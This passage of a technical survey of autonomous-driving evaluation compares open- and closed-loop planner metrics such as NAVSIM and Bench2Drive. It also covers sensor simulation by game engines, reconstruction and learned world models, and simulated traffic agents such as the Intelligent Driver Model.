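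| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, others replay | Closed loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

In one comparison of driving planners, PDM-Open predicted the human driver's path most accurately but drove badly. PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives the car's recent motion and the centreline of its lane, but no information about other traffic. In one scenario, its errors accumulated until the car left the road. In the same scenario, the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old for following the car ahead at a safe distance, chose a different lane from the human but stayed safely in it.

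PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the one that scores highest. Its scoring rule closely resembles nuPlan's, which gives the planner an advantage. PDM-Hybrid adds a neural network that corrects the plan only beyond the first two seconds. The controller doesn't use that part of the plan, so the two planners got identical closed-loop scores, but the correction raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84. I find this more persuasive than any of the correlations, because it shows a large open-loop gain with no change in the driving.

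Closed-loop tests can also mislead. In the last row of the table, the human's own drive scored 94 when other road users repeated their recorded movements and 80 when they reacted, presumably because the simulated drivers no longer left the same gaps. nuPlan also gives every planner the true positions of surrounding objects, so the results don't measure the effect of perception errors.

### Simulating the next four seconds

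Instead of measuring displacement, NAVSIM rolls a single plan forward from a recorded scene, in the short simulation described earlier. The plan covers four seconds, and a controller and a simple model of the car's motion follow it in steps of a tenth of a second. The result is the PDM Score:

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

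NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road. EP (ego progress) is the car's progress as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve. TTC (time to collision) drops from 1 to 0 if the car would soon hit something at its current speed and heading. C measures comfort.

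In the lorry example, planner A could now get full marks and planner B would get 0. The formula penalises timid driving less. A car that stays stationary with a clear road ahead would still score 7/12, or 0.58.

*NAVSIM* also describes removing easy scenes, where a car that held its speed and heading would score above 0.8, and scenes where the human driver's own path scored below 0.8, often because of faulty labels. The average score for the constant-speed car fell from 79% to 22%, and the human's rose from 91% to 95%. The filtered set is much better for comparing planners, but it no longer reflects how often each situation occurs in real traffic, so its collision figures can't be read as a rate per kilometre.

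In the researchers' own comparison on nuPlan, the PDM Score agreed with closed-loop results better than displacement measures did. Some of that agreement was built in, because the PDM Score reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score and the other vehicles in most of those closed-loop runs also replayed their recordings. When Aich and colleagues tried the score in CARLA, where traffic reacts and the physics is more complex, it agreed less well with the driving results than on nuPlan.

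### Eight planners on two benchmarks

The most direct recent evidence comes from May 2026. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. Bench2Drive multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes but does both gets 42 points out of 100. Eight methods had complete results on both benchmarks:

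| Method | NAVSIM PDM Score | NAVSIM collision measure | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
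| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between the PDM Score and the driving score is 0.90, and the two scores put 25 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order. That is far better than displacement error, for which the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 across seven methods. (The sign is the right one, since a lower error is better, but the relation is weak. The figures in the paper's own table work out at about −0.14, which is weaker still.)

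All three reversed pairs involve only the five methods with the highest PDM Scores, which are the ones a team would be choosing between. Among the top four, the rank correlation is only 0.6, and the method ranked first on NAVSIM is second on Bench2Drive.

Progress alone had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for the collision measure. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, so it differed little between them, and its lower correlation doesn't show that collisions matter less. With only eight methods, the approximate 95% intervals are also very wide, from about 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and from −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions.

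The paper's explanation for the SafeDrive result is that cautious driving scores well on NAVSIM but loses points for slowness on Bench2Drive. I doubt this fully explains the result, because the driving scores in the table follow a protocol that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, which both beat it on Bench2Drive.

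A broader version of the argument is more plausible. A slightly slow planner loses about 2% of its progress score over four seconds. On a longer route, the same planner may miss a green light, wait through the red and eventually run out of time. The paper calls this a snowball effect and presents it only as a possible explanation, because the study didn't test causes.

Its data have other weaknesses. Most of the published driving scores probably come from single runs, and the same model can vary by about 5 points between runs, which is more than the gap between Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. The methods differ in network size, sensors and training data as well as in how they plan. The reference scores come from the CARLA simulator, so a correlation of 0.90 with them doesn't establish how strong the correlation would be with driving on real roads.

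### Testing recovery with images made in advance

NAVSIM tests a single plan that always starts from the human driver's position, so it can't show whether the policy recovers from its own drift. *Pseudo-simulation*, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this without a full closed loop. Before testing any planner, the researchers render images from positions near the recorded path, with the car displaced, turned or moving at a different speed. The planner first plans from the real scene, then from these altered ones. Its results count for more in the altered scenes closest to where its first plan would have taken the car.

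If the first plan ends half a metre to the left of the human's path, the most important follow-up scene is one that starts about there. A planner scores well in that scene if it steers back rather than continuing towards the kerb. Since the images already exist, a team can score all the scenes in parallel and reuse them for every planner. This is the same idea as the side cameras of 2018, with a much wider choice of viewpoints.

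The 0.89 correlation with closed-loop scores across 83 planners, mentioned earlier, comes from this test. The correlation is strong, but the test follows the consequences of a plan for only one further step, so it can't show a car getting stuck at a junction for a minute, or a series of small errors that becomes dangerous only after the fifth.

NAVSIM v2 includes this design and a longer list of measures, such as whether the planner obeys traffic lights and keeps to its lane. It also waives a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule. This removes some false alarms, such as penalties for crossing a line to get around an obstruction, but it could also excuse a planner for copying bad driving.

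### Which questions need a closed loop

The team can check this by imagining that the car had ended up a metre to the side of the human driver's path, or that the driver behind had braked. If the answer to the team's question could change in either case, recorded data can't provide it.

Recorded data are enough to check whether a policy responds to a red light in a particular image, or whether a new version does worse than the old one on 500 known difficult scenes. They can also expose clear faults, such as a plan that runs through a pedestrian one second ahead, and the team needs no simulator to confirm them. A clean result is much weaker evidence than a fault, because the recordings cover only the situations that the human driver got into.

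Testing recovery, merging, negotiating a junction or finishing a long route requires a closed loop, as does estimating how often the car will crash. If the result depends on how other road users respond, they have to react in the simulation too. *DriveE2E* uses log replay partly because its researchers consider current reactive models immature and unstable at dense intersections. That choice is reasonable for testing steering but poor for testing a merge.

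Many researchers now report results from both recorded data and closed-loop simulation. *BLUE* (2026) combines three CARLA benchmarks with NAVSIM, which adds real camera images but leaves out long-term interaction. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) tests planners on NAVSIM v2 and then in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded images.

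A team with forty candidate policies can sensibly use recorded data to make a shortlist. Ranking is probably safest when the candidates are closely related. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* cites a finding from Waymo, the self-driving company, that open-loop error predicts closed-loop failures as one family of models grows, but that the relationship does not hold between families. The team can check whether its shortlist is reliable by running the ten candidates with the best open-loop scores in closed loop, along with five chosen at random from the rest. If one of those five drives better than most of the ten, shortlisting by open-loop score is excluding good policies. On nuPlan, it would have excluded PDM-Closed, which drove as well as any policy in the comparison.

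## Build the simulated road and its sensors

A closed-loop driving test has to compute what the car's sensors would record after each action. The difficulty depends on what input the system under test takes. If a planner receives a list of nearby objects, the simulator only has to update the list, but if one neural network turns camera images into steering, the simulator has to produce new images from the car's new position many times a second.

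Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, sort driving simulators into four levels of visual realism, which correspond to four ways of building the world:

| Method | Inputs | What it computes | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level simulation | Map; position and size of each road user | New positions, and whether any boxes overlap | Very little computing | Perception is perfect unless the team adds errors |
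| Game engine | Hand-made 3D models, materials and lights | Physics, then an image of the visible surfaces | Artists' time | Images differ from those the network learned on |
| Reconstruction | A recorded drive with camera positions | The recorded scene from a new viewpoint | A recording and a fitting run for every scene | Blur, ghosts and holes away from the recorded route |
| Learned world model | A first image, a map or text, and the car's actions | The next images or laser points | Training, then heavy computing in every run | Drift, and objects that appear or vanish |

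### Object lists and vehicle motion

An object-level simulator stores each road user as a box with a position, heading and speed. It doesn't render images, so one computer can run many simulations at once. Researchers usually use these simulators, such as Waymax and PufferDrive, for large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. The simulators also work for testing a planner on its own. They leave out too much to test the whole car, although the perception error models described earlier can add back some of the missing perception mistakes.

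Most simulators also need a model of the car itself, whatever they do about pictures. A common simple choice is the bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel:

$$\dot{x}=v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot{y}=v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot{\theta}=\frac{v}{L}\tan\delta.$$

Here $(x,y)$ is the position of the rear axle, $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the heading, $L$ is the distance between the axles and $\delta$ is the angle of the front wheel. The bicycle model works well at low speed but assumes that the tyres never slide. To take a bend of radius 50 metres at 20 m/s, a car needs a sideways acceleration of $20^2/50=8$ m/s². A wet road probably can't supply that much, but the simulated car will still follow the bend. A test of emergency swerves therefore needs a tyre model that includes sliding.

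Timing errors are easier to overlook. At 15 m/s, a brake that responds 0.2 seconds late adds 3 metres to the stopping distance, and the car travels 1.5 metres before an image delayed by 0.1 seconds reaches the planner. Many cameras also record an image row by row, so a cyclist crossing quickly looks slanted. A simulator that delivers perfect images instantly will make the car look a little safer than it is.

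### Game engines

CARLA, the simulator used in several of the experiments described so far, uses a video game engine. Artists build the streets, vehicles and people as 3D models. For each camera frame, the engine finds which surface each pixel shows and calculates how the light falls on it. To simulate lidar, it sends out virtual rays and records how far each one travels before hitting something.

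Engineers control everything in a simulated world, and can move a child behind a parked car by 20 centimetres between runs. But they have to build each street, and a network trained on real photographs may behave strangely when it receives computer-generated images, so the images themselves might cause a crash in the simulation.

### From a recorded drive to a scene

*Reconstruction* starts from real images instead. One family of methods, neural radiance fields, trains a network to give the colour and density at any point in space. Another, *3D Gaussian splatting*, represents the scene as a huge number of soft coloured blobs. To find the colour $C$ of a pixel, the renderer sorts the blobs along the line of sight and blends them from front to back:

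$$C=\sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that pixel. The product is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front. If a red blob with an opacity of 0.5 is in front of a solid grey wall, the pixel is half red and half grey.

Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, describe an open-source tool that turns a recorded drive into a CARLA scenario with splatted images. It works roughly as follows:

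1. The tool extracts the camera images and works out where the camera was for each one. Sensors run at different rates, so it interpolates between timestamps.
2. It removes the car's own bonnet from the images and masks the sky, so that the model fits only the fixed parts of the scene. It then cuts the route into overlapping pieces.
3. A program called COLMAP matches details, such as the corner of a window, across many images. From the way each detail shifts, it calculates a sparse cloud of 3D points and the camera positions.
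4. The fitting program starts with blobs at those points, renders the view from a recorded camera position and compares it with the real image. It adjusts the blobs to shrink the difference, then repeats this for the other images until the match is good.
5. Blobs have no solid surfaces to drive on or hit, so the tool builds a matching physical world. It takes the road layout from OpenStreetMap and detects the parked cars in the camera images or lidar scans. A person can then correct their positions by hand.
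6. Finally, it aligns the coordinates of the two worlds. In each step of a test, CARLA moves the car and the splat model renders the view from the camera's new position.

(Small slips in the last step matter. A recording may give the position of the rear axle while CARLA uses the centre of the vehicle, and on an ordinary car those points are more than a metre apart. Cam2Sim exports the route in both forms.)

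Moving road users need extra work because they occupy a different place in every image. A simulator can fit a separate set of blobs to each vehicle and move each set as a unit, but Cam2Sim doesn't yet reconstruct moving objects. People are harder to reconstruct than cars because their limbs bend. Basant and colleagues list walking pedestrians and windscreen wipers among the things reconstruction still handles badly. They also describe work on making simulated sensors more realistic, such as NeuRAD (2024), which models row-by-row camera exposure, the spread of laser beams and laser pulses that never return.

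### Why quality falls away from the route

The fitting program only checks the scene from the recorded positions. Some surfaces, such as the pavement behind a parked van, never appeared in the recording. If the simulated car moves two metres to the side, the camera should show that pavement, but the model has no data for it.

Surfaces that did appear can also be in the wrong place. When a car drives straight ahead, an object near the centre of the image hardly shifts from frame to frame, so the images say little about how far away it is. Suppose a lamp-post stands $d$ metres ahead and the program places it at $d'$ metres. From the recorded path, it looks right. If the camera moves sideways by $s$, the post appears out of place by

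$$s\,\frac{|d'-d|}{d'}.$$

With $d=20$ and $d'=22$, the post appears about 2 centimetres out of place from a camera 20 centimetres off the route, and 18 centimetres out of place from a camera 2 metres off. Thousands of blobs with slightly wrong distances then produce blur and double edges.

Basant and colleagues measured this decline. They recorded the paths that several driving policies took in closed loop, then replayed each path in both NVIDIA's reconstruction software, NuRec, and their own learned world model, OmniDreams. They grouped the resulting videos by average distance from the original drive. Near the original route, videos from the two systems were about equally realistic. Farther away, NuRec's quality fell sharply, while that of OmniDreams fell much less.

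Their score was the *Fréchet video distance* (FVD), which many papers on generated video report. A trained network first turns each video into a list of numbers that summarise its appearance and motion. The score then compares the average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of those numbers for the real videos ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FVD}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

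A lower FVD is better. FVD compares whole collections of videos, so one missing pedestrian in one clip would hardly change it. It measures general realism reasonably well, but it is a poor way to judge whether a safety test is fair.

### What the images did to the driving

Cam2Sim's most useful experiment measured driving as well as image quality. Jannussi and colleagues tested a research car on a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and cars parked on the roadway. DAVE-2, a neural network, steered using the front camera, while a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. They then ran the same network in a simulated copy of the street, once with ordinary CARLA images and once with splatted images. They did three runs in each condition.

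| | Real street | Splatted images | CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Share of route covered | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Positions outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67.3% | Not reported |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.17 | 0.87 | Not reported |

Two of the CARLA runs ended off the road, and one ended in a crash with a car. The network had just driven the same street three times, so a team with only the CARLA runs would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't drive there.

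The splatted images fixed the most obvious failure but didn't reproduce the real driving. The simulated car steered more smoothly than the real one and spent two-thirds of its time outside the corridor, where it was on average about half a metre past the edge. A half-metre difference can be enough to make a car scrape a parked van, so this simulator could show that the network gets down the street but not how much room it leaves.

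There were also only six simulated runs. Even if the choice of images made no difference, all three completions would fall on one kind of image and all three failures on the other about one time in ten. With three completions in three runs, the true completion rate could be as low as 29%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The comparison also probably put game engines at a disadvantage, because Cam2Sim doesn't yet rebuild roadside elements, so the CARLA street was likely barer than one carefully made by artists.

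The image scores improved along with the driving. The typical pixel error fell from about 27% of the full brightness range with CARLA images to 15% with splats (calculated from the published signal-to-noise ratios). But neither figure would have been enough to predict that one car would finish and the other would leave the road.

### Generating the next half-second

OmniDreams, a learned world model that NVIDIA published in June 2026, is a useful example because its paper describes the whole loop. Its developers started from a general video model and trained it further on about 21,000 hours of driving in 15 countries.

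An ordinary video generator can produce a whole clip at once and use the later frames to improve the earlier ones. A simulator can't do this because the later frames depend on actions that the policy hasn't chosen yet. OmniDreams therefore generates video in short chunks. If $x^i$ is chunk $i$ and $c^i$ holds the conditions for that chunk, then

$$p(x^{1:T}\mid c^{1:T})=\prod_{i=1}^{T}p\big(x^i\mid x^{<i},c^{\le i}\big).$$

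Supplying the car's action through $c^i$ is called *action conditioning*. OmniDreams does this indirectly. The policy plans a path, and AlpaSim, NVIDIA's driving simulator, moves the car along it. Software then draws a plain diagram of the scene from the camera's new position, with lines for the lanes and boxes for the road users. The network receives this diagram, the recent frames and a text description of the weather and surroundings. Starting from random noise, it produces realistic images in two passes.

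This arrangement makes it harder for the network to ignore the policy's action. If the car moves left, the lane lines in the diagram move right. The network might still draw the lanes in the wrong place, but the team can compare the picture with the diagram.

Chunks also delay the car's reactions. With four cameras, each chunk has 16 frames at 30 frames a second, and the car has to commit to its path for those 0.53 seconds. At 50 km/h it travels 7.4 metres in that time. If a pedestrian steps out just after a chunk begins, a policy that would normally replan ten times a second can't respond until the chunk ends, so the car could hit someone in this simulator whom it would have avoided on the road.

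Basant and colleagues acknowledge that OmniDreams also needs much more computing than reconstruction. One GB300, a top-end NVIDIA processor for data centres, generates 68 frames a second for a single camera but only 12 frames a second for each of four cameras. Sixteen GB300s reach 105 frames a second.

### Drift over long runs

After the first chunk, the network works from its own output. If one chunk makes the road surface slightly too smooth, the next chunk starts from that smoother road and may make it smoother still. Ross and Bagnell described the same compounding of errors in driving learned by imitation, but here it affects the simulator as well as the car.

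A partial cure is to let the network continue from its own frames during training, so that it learns to work from flawed images. Basant and colleagues used this method, called Self Forcing, and then trained the network further with the help of a second model that could handle longer videos. They divided 20-second runs into quarters and compared each with real video:

| FVD (lower is better) | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
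|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 109 | 183 | 258 | 409 |
| After the extra training | 96 | 151 | 203 | 268 |

The extra training helped a lot, but the last five seconds still scored 2.8 times worse than the first five. The paper reports decent quality after several minutes but gives no measurement. A policy that fails 18 seconds into a run may be responding to images unlike anything its cameras would record, so the team should check whether failures cluster late in the runs.

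The four-camera version also has a short memory. To save time, it directly uses only the last 32 frames, about a second, plus the first frame. If a red van leaves the view for five seconds, its box keeps it in the right place, but little prevents it from returning in another colour.

### Objects that appear and vanish

Changes of colour in a generated picture are usually harmless, but the picture can also disagree with the simulator's list of objects. If the list includes a pedestrian at the kerb but the network generates an empty pavement, the car drives on, its box overlaps the pedestrian's, and the log records a collision that no camera system could have avoided. The picture can also show a pedestrian who isn't on the list. A good policy then brakes and appears overcautious, while a bad one can drive through the figure without a collision being logged.

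Basant and colleagues ran into this conflict when they edited unusual objects into the opening image. The diagram had no box for the new object, so the picture developed artefacts and the object moved inconsistently. They trained another version with some of the moving boxes removed at random, so that the network learned to continue an object's motion from earlier frames. The results look more natural, but an animal added this way still has no box, so engineers have to add one if they want the collision check to count it. Training a network to generate moving objects without boxes could also make it more likely to add objects that nobody put in the scene.

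The paper gives only an indirect measure of vanished or invented objects, from running a standard vehicle detector on the generated video. The detector's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.400 with the original image decoder and 0.376 with the faster decoder behind the speeds quoted above. FVD also worsened, from 24.8 to 45.4, so the fastest configuration doesn't have the best quality. (These values come from different clips than those in the drift table, so the two sets aren't comparable.) The paper doesn't report the detector's score on the matching real video, so readers can't tell how much of the shortfall comes from the generator rather than the detector.

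A team can check more directly by running a detector on every generated frame and comparing its output with the list of objects that should be visible. Detectors also make mistakes on real video, so the team needs to know that error rate first. For runs that end in a collision, a person can watch the last few seconds.

### The companies' own world models

Waymo, Baidu and Wayve have all announced learned world models for testing their cars, with much less published evidence than NVIDIA's.

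Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D environments, to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control it with driving actions, a layout of the road and its users, or text. It can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo says the model stays realistic on routes where Gaussian splats break down, and that a more efficient version can run longer scenes. However, The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* (2026) notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation.

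Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado and an elephant. Genie 3 learned about such things from ordinary video, and further training taught it to turn that knowledge into laser measurements. The method is appealing because it can produce scenes that Waymo describes as almost impossible to record at scale. Its main difficulty is that, for the same reason, there is little real lidar data to compare them with. If the car fails to stop for the simulated elephant, engineers have a useful lead, but a successful stop doesn't show that the car would stop for a real one.

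Baidu launched Apollo World on 3 November 2026. Lucia (2026) reports in *Baidu Tests a New Way to Train Robotaxis* that the system generates camera and lidar data in a closed loop, includes cars and pedestrians that react, and can simulate complete trips. Baidu trained it on more than a billion frames and says it already uses the system to test its robotaxis. According to *用 AI 教 AI 开车，百度 Apollo World 世界模型亮相* (IT之家, 2026), Baidu's criteria for a world model include physical accuracy and whether objects drift during long runs. These criteria are sensible, but Lucia's report gives no measured results for either and mentions no outside evaluation.

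The numbers that Baidu did release concern scale. According to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), a new version of the driving software carries passengers only after an average of more than 700,000 km on real roads with a safety operator. *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Baidu's claim that Apollo World can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day. At that rate, it would cover the road-test distance in a week. At an average of 30 km/h, 100,000 km is 3,333 hours of driving. If Apollo World needed as much computing as OmniDreams does with four cameras, generating that distance every day would keep roughly 340 GB300 processors running around the clock. The simulated week could replace road tests only if the generated world neither hides failures nor creates them, which can't be judged from the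 distance driven.

Wayve, a British self-driving company, has published more about its GAIA-2 model than about the successor, GAIA-3. Russell, Hu and colleagues describe *GAIA-2* (2025), which generates consistent video for several cameras at once in British, American and German surroundings. It works on a compressed form of the video and can take conditions from a separate driving model. GAIA-3 came out in December 2025. James (2025) reports in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that Wayve built it specifically to evaluate driving systems. EVMagz gives its size as 15 billion parameters, about twice that of GAIA-2, with roughly ten times as much training data. Its size and intended use are not evidence that a car's failures in GAIA-3 match its failures on the road.

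Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model meant for safety-critical use.

### Comparing a reconstructed world with a generated one

In a comparison of driving behaviour published by NVIDIA, Basant and colleagues ran four policies through 501 recorded 20-second scenes, first with images from NuRec and then from OmniDreams. The traffic, physics and starting positions stayed the same. The four policies ranked in the same order by total incidents (collisions and departures from the road) in both simulators. Basant and colleagues call this direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

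The experiment supports only a narrower conclusion, that near a recorded route, replacing reconstructed images with generated ones didn't change which of these four policies looked best. Three of the four were the same driving model with four, two and one cameras, and almost any reasonable simulator would show it getting worse as it lost cameras. The fourth, which came first in both simulators, was built from OmniDreams. No car drove a real road. The experiment used NuRec in place of reality, on the grounds that it is accurate near the recorded route, and the scoring ignored any incident more than 4 metres from that route. That limit makes NuRec a fairer reference but excludes the large deviations where a generated world should be most useful.

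### Choosing and combining the methods

Teams can combine methods in a single test. Cam2Sim combines a game engine's physics with reconstructed images. One of Waymo's demonstrations begins with a real event and switches to generated sensor data partway through. Basant and colleagues trained a version of OmniDreams to remove blur and ghosting from NuRec's images while keeping the layout of the scene. The advantage is that most of the picture still comes from the real street, but the network might also remove a badly reconstructed pedestrian.

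The adequate method that needs the fewest resources is usually the simplest one in which the suspected failure can still happen. For example, a simulation that represents vehicles as boxes can reveal a planner's bad lane change, but testing for a missed pedestrian in low sun requires images that reproduce the sunlight accurately.

| Question | Method to start with | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Does the planner choose safe gaps when it has the correct object positions? | Object-level simulation | Add perception errors before judging the whole car |
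| At what distance does a child stepping out become unavoidable? | Game engine | First check that the network drives normally on artificial images |
| Would the new software have avoided last week's near miss? | Reconstruction | Flag runs that stray far from the recorded route |
| Can the car recover after a wide swerve on a recorded street? | Learned world model, or reconstruction with generated corrections | Compare the images with the list of objects |
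| How does the camera system react to a flood or an unusual animal? | Learned world model | Treat failures as leads and passes as weak evidence |
| Does the car skid during an emergency stop? | Any method with a detailed tyre model | Test the tyre model on a track; better images won't help |
| Does a fault develop over a ten-minute trip? | Object-level simulation for planning; a game engine if cameras matter | Generated images may drift long before the trip ends |

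## Simulate the other road users

Suppose a car is following the test car at 15 m/s, 20 metres behind it. In the recording, the test car's human driver braked for a fallen branch at 3 m/s², and the follower braked equally hard a second later and stopped 5 metres behind the test car. The new software detects the branch sooner and brakes a second earlier than the human did, so the test car stops 15 metres further back. Under log replay, the follower still drives to its recorded stopping place, which is now 10 metres beyond the test car's rear bumper. The simulator reports a rear-end crash, although a real driver would probably have braked earlier too.

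Such false alarms are common. *NuPlan* (2021) cites earlier work in which most interventions in closed-loop replay happened because the other vehicles couldn't react. The paper's benchmark, also called nuPlan, reduces false alarms by penalising only collisions that the tested car causes. But under that rule, a car that brakes hard for a shadow and gets hit from behind can also escape a penalty.

Simulated road users who always give way cause the opposite error. If the test car pulls out into a gap that is far too small and every simulated driver brakes in time, the log shows no crash. This error is probably worse, because engineers investigate crashes but rarely look into runs without one.

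A *simulated agent* is a model of another road user that acts, and may react, inside the simulation. According to *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), replayed road users are much more aggressive than real ones, while agents that follow simple rules are too accommodating. A realistic agent lies between the two and should occasionally behave like a distracted driver who brakes too late.

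### The Intelligent Driver Model

The usual rule-based agent is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\dot v=a\,(1-F-G),\qquad F=(v/v_0)^{\delta},\qquad G=(s^*/s)^2,\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

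The term $F$ lowers the acceleration as the vehicle speeds up, and $G$ lowers it as the gap shrinks. Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ is the maximum acceleration and $b$ is a comfortable braking rate. The exponent $\delta$, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, controls how quickly the acceleration fades as the vehicle nears $v_0$. The desired gap $s^*$ is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the distance covered in a time headway $T$, and an extra margin for closing in on the vehicle ahead.

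With $v_0=15$ m/s, $a=b=2$ m/s², $s_0=2$ m and $T=1.5$ s, a driver at 12 m/s who is 30 metres behind a car doing 8 m/s has a desired gap of $2+18+12=32$ metres. The acceleration is $2\,[1-0.41-1.14]\approx-1.1$ m/s², which is gentle braking.

Now the test car pulls out at 2 m/s, only 12 metres ahead of the same driver. The desired gap becomes 50 metres and the formula gives about −34 m/s², roughly four times the braking that good tyres can deliver on a dry road. The simulated driver also reacts instantly. A real driver who took one second to react would use up 10 of the 12 metres before braking and then need to brake at 25 m/s², so the cars would collide. Treiber and colleagues count the absence of accidents as an advantage of their model, and it is one for studying traffic jams. In a safety test, the team should limit the braking to what tyres can deliver and add a reaction time.

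The model also covers only a single lane. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes IDM vehicles that respond only to whatever is directly ahead of them, so they keep to their lane's centreline through a junction and force their way past the test car. The same agent can therefore be too accommodating to a car in front and too aggressive towards one arriving from the side.

### How the agents change the ranking

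Peng and colleagues ran the same planners on nuPlan's difficult scenes twice, first among IDM agents and then among agents that had learned from recorded traffic:

| Planner | Score with IDM agents | Score with learned agents |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 67 |
| PDM-Closed | 75 | 67 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 69 | 76 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 62 | 57 |
| PlanTF | 60 | 73 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 69 | 86 |

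PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid, the best planners when IDM agents drove the other vehicles, fell behind both learned planners. They build their plans with the IDM, so they probably benefit when the other vehicles follow the same formula. On a random sample of scenes, though, PDM-Closed stayed ahead of Diffusion-Planner, 91 to 88.

The second ranking isn't necessarily the right one, since nobody compared either ranking with results on a real road. Diffusion-Planner uses the same type of network as the learned agents, which might give it a similar advantage, although PlanTF has a different design and gained even more. The jump in the human's score suggests that the learned agents leave more natural gaps. But only the vehicles that interact most with the test car follow the learned model. The rest replay the recording, which suits a car that repeats its own recorded drive.

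The agents also affect the measured gap between two planners. *MDG* (2025) lists results in which PDM-Closed beats Diffusion-Planner by 3 points when other vehicles replay their recorded motion and by 9 when they react.

### Agents that learn from recorded traffic

A learned agent is a neural network trained to predict what each road user does next from the map and everyone's recent movements. One such model, SMART, has a vocabulary of short movements and predicts the next one much as a language model predicts the next word. Diffusion models start with random paths and refine them in steps.

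The paths also have to make sense together. Suppose two cars meet where parked vans leave room for only one, and each goes first half the time. If the simulator samples their paths separately, both cars enter the gap in a quarter of the runs and both wait in another quarter. A *joint future* is a single sample of everyone's movements together, so one car goes and the other waits.

Learned agents drift when they run on their own output, as learned driving policies and generated video do. Montali and colleagues measured the effect with Wayformer, a network trained to predict recorded motion. On a realism scale from 0 to 1, its agents scored 0.575 when they replanned twice a second and 0.338 when they replanned ten times a second, which feeds the network's errors back to it five times as often.

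Replanning less often hides the drift but also delays the agents' reactions to the test car. One entry in Waymo's 2023 contest replanned only every two seconds, and a car at 15 m/s covers 30 metres in that time.

*Closed-loop training* addresses the cause by running the network on its own output during training, as with OmniDreams. The 2023 contest winner was the only entry trained this way. *RLFTSim* (2026) goes further by using the contest's realism score as the reward for reinforcement learning, so a higher score is weaker evidence that the traffic is realistic.

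Another remedy is *self-play*, in which copies of a policy drive among one another and learn by trial and error. They get into many near misses that recordings rarely contain, but they may also settle on habits that no human driver has. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives a realism score of 0.68 for pure self-play and 0.725 when some human driving guides the training. A model that imitates recordings scored 0.755, even though it crashed more and completed fewer of its tasks. (These three scores are comparable only with each other.)

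### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

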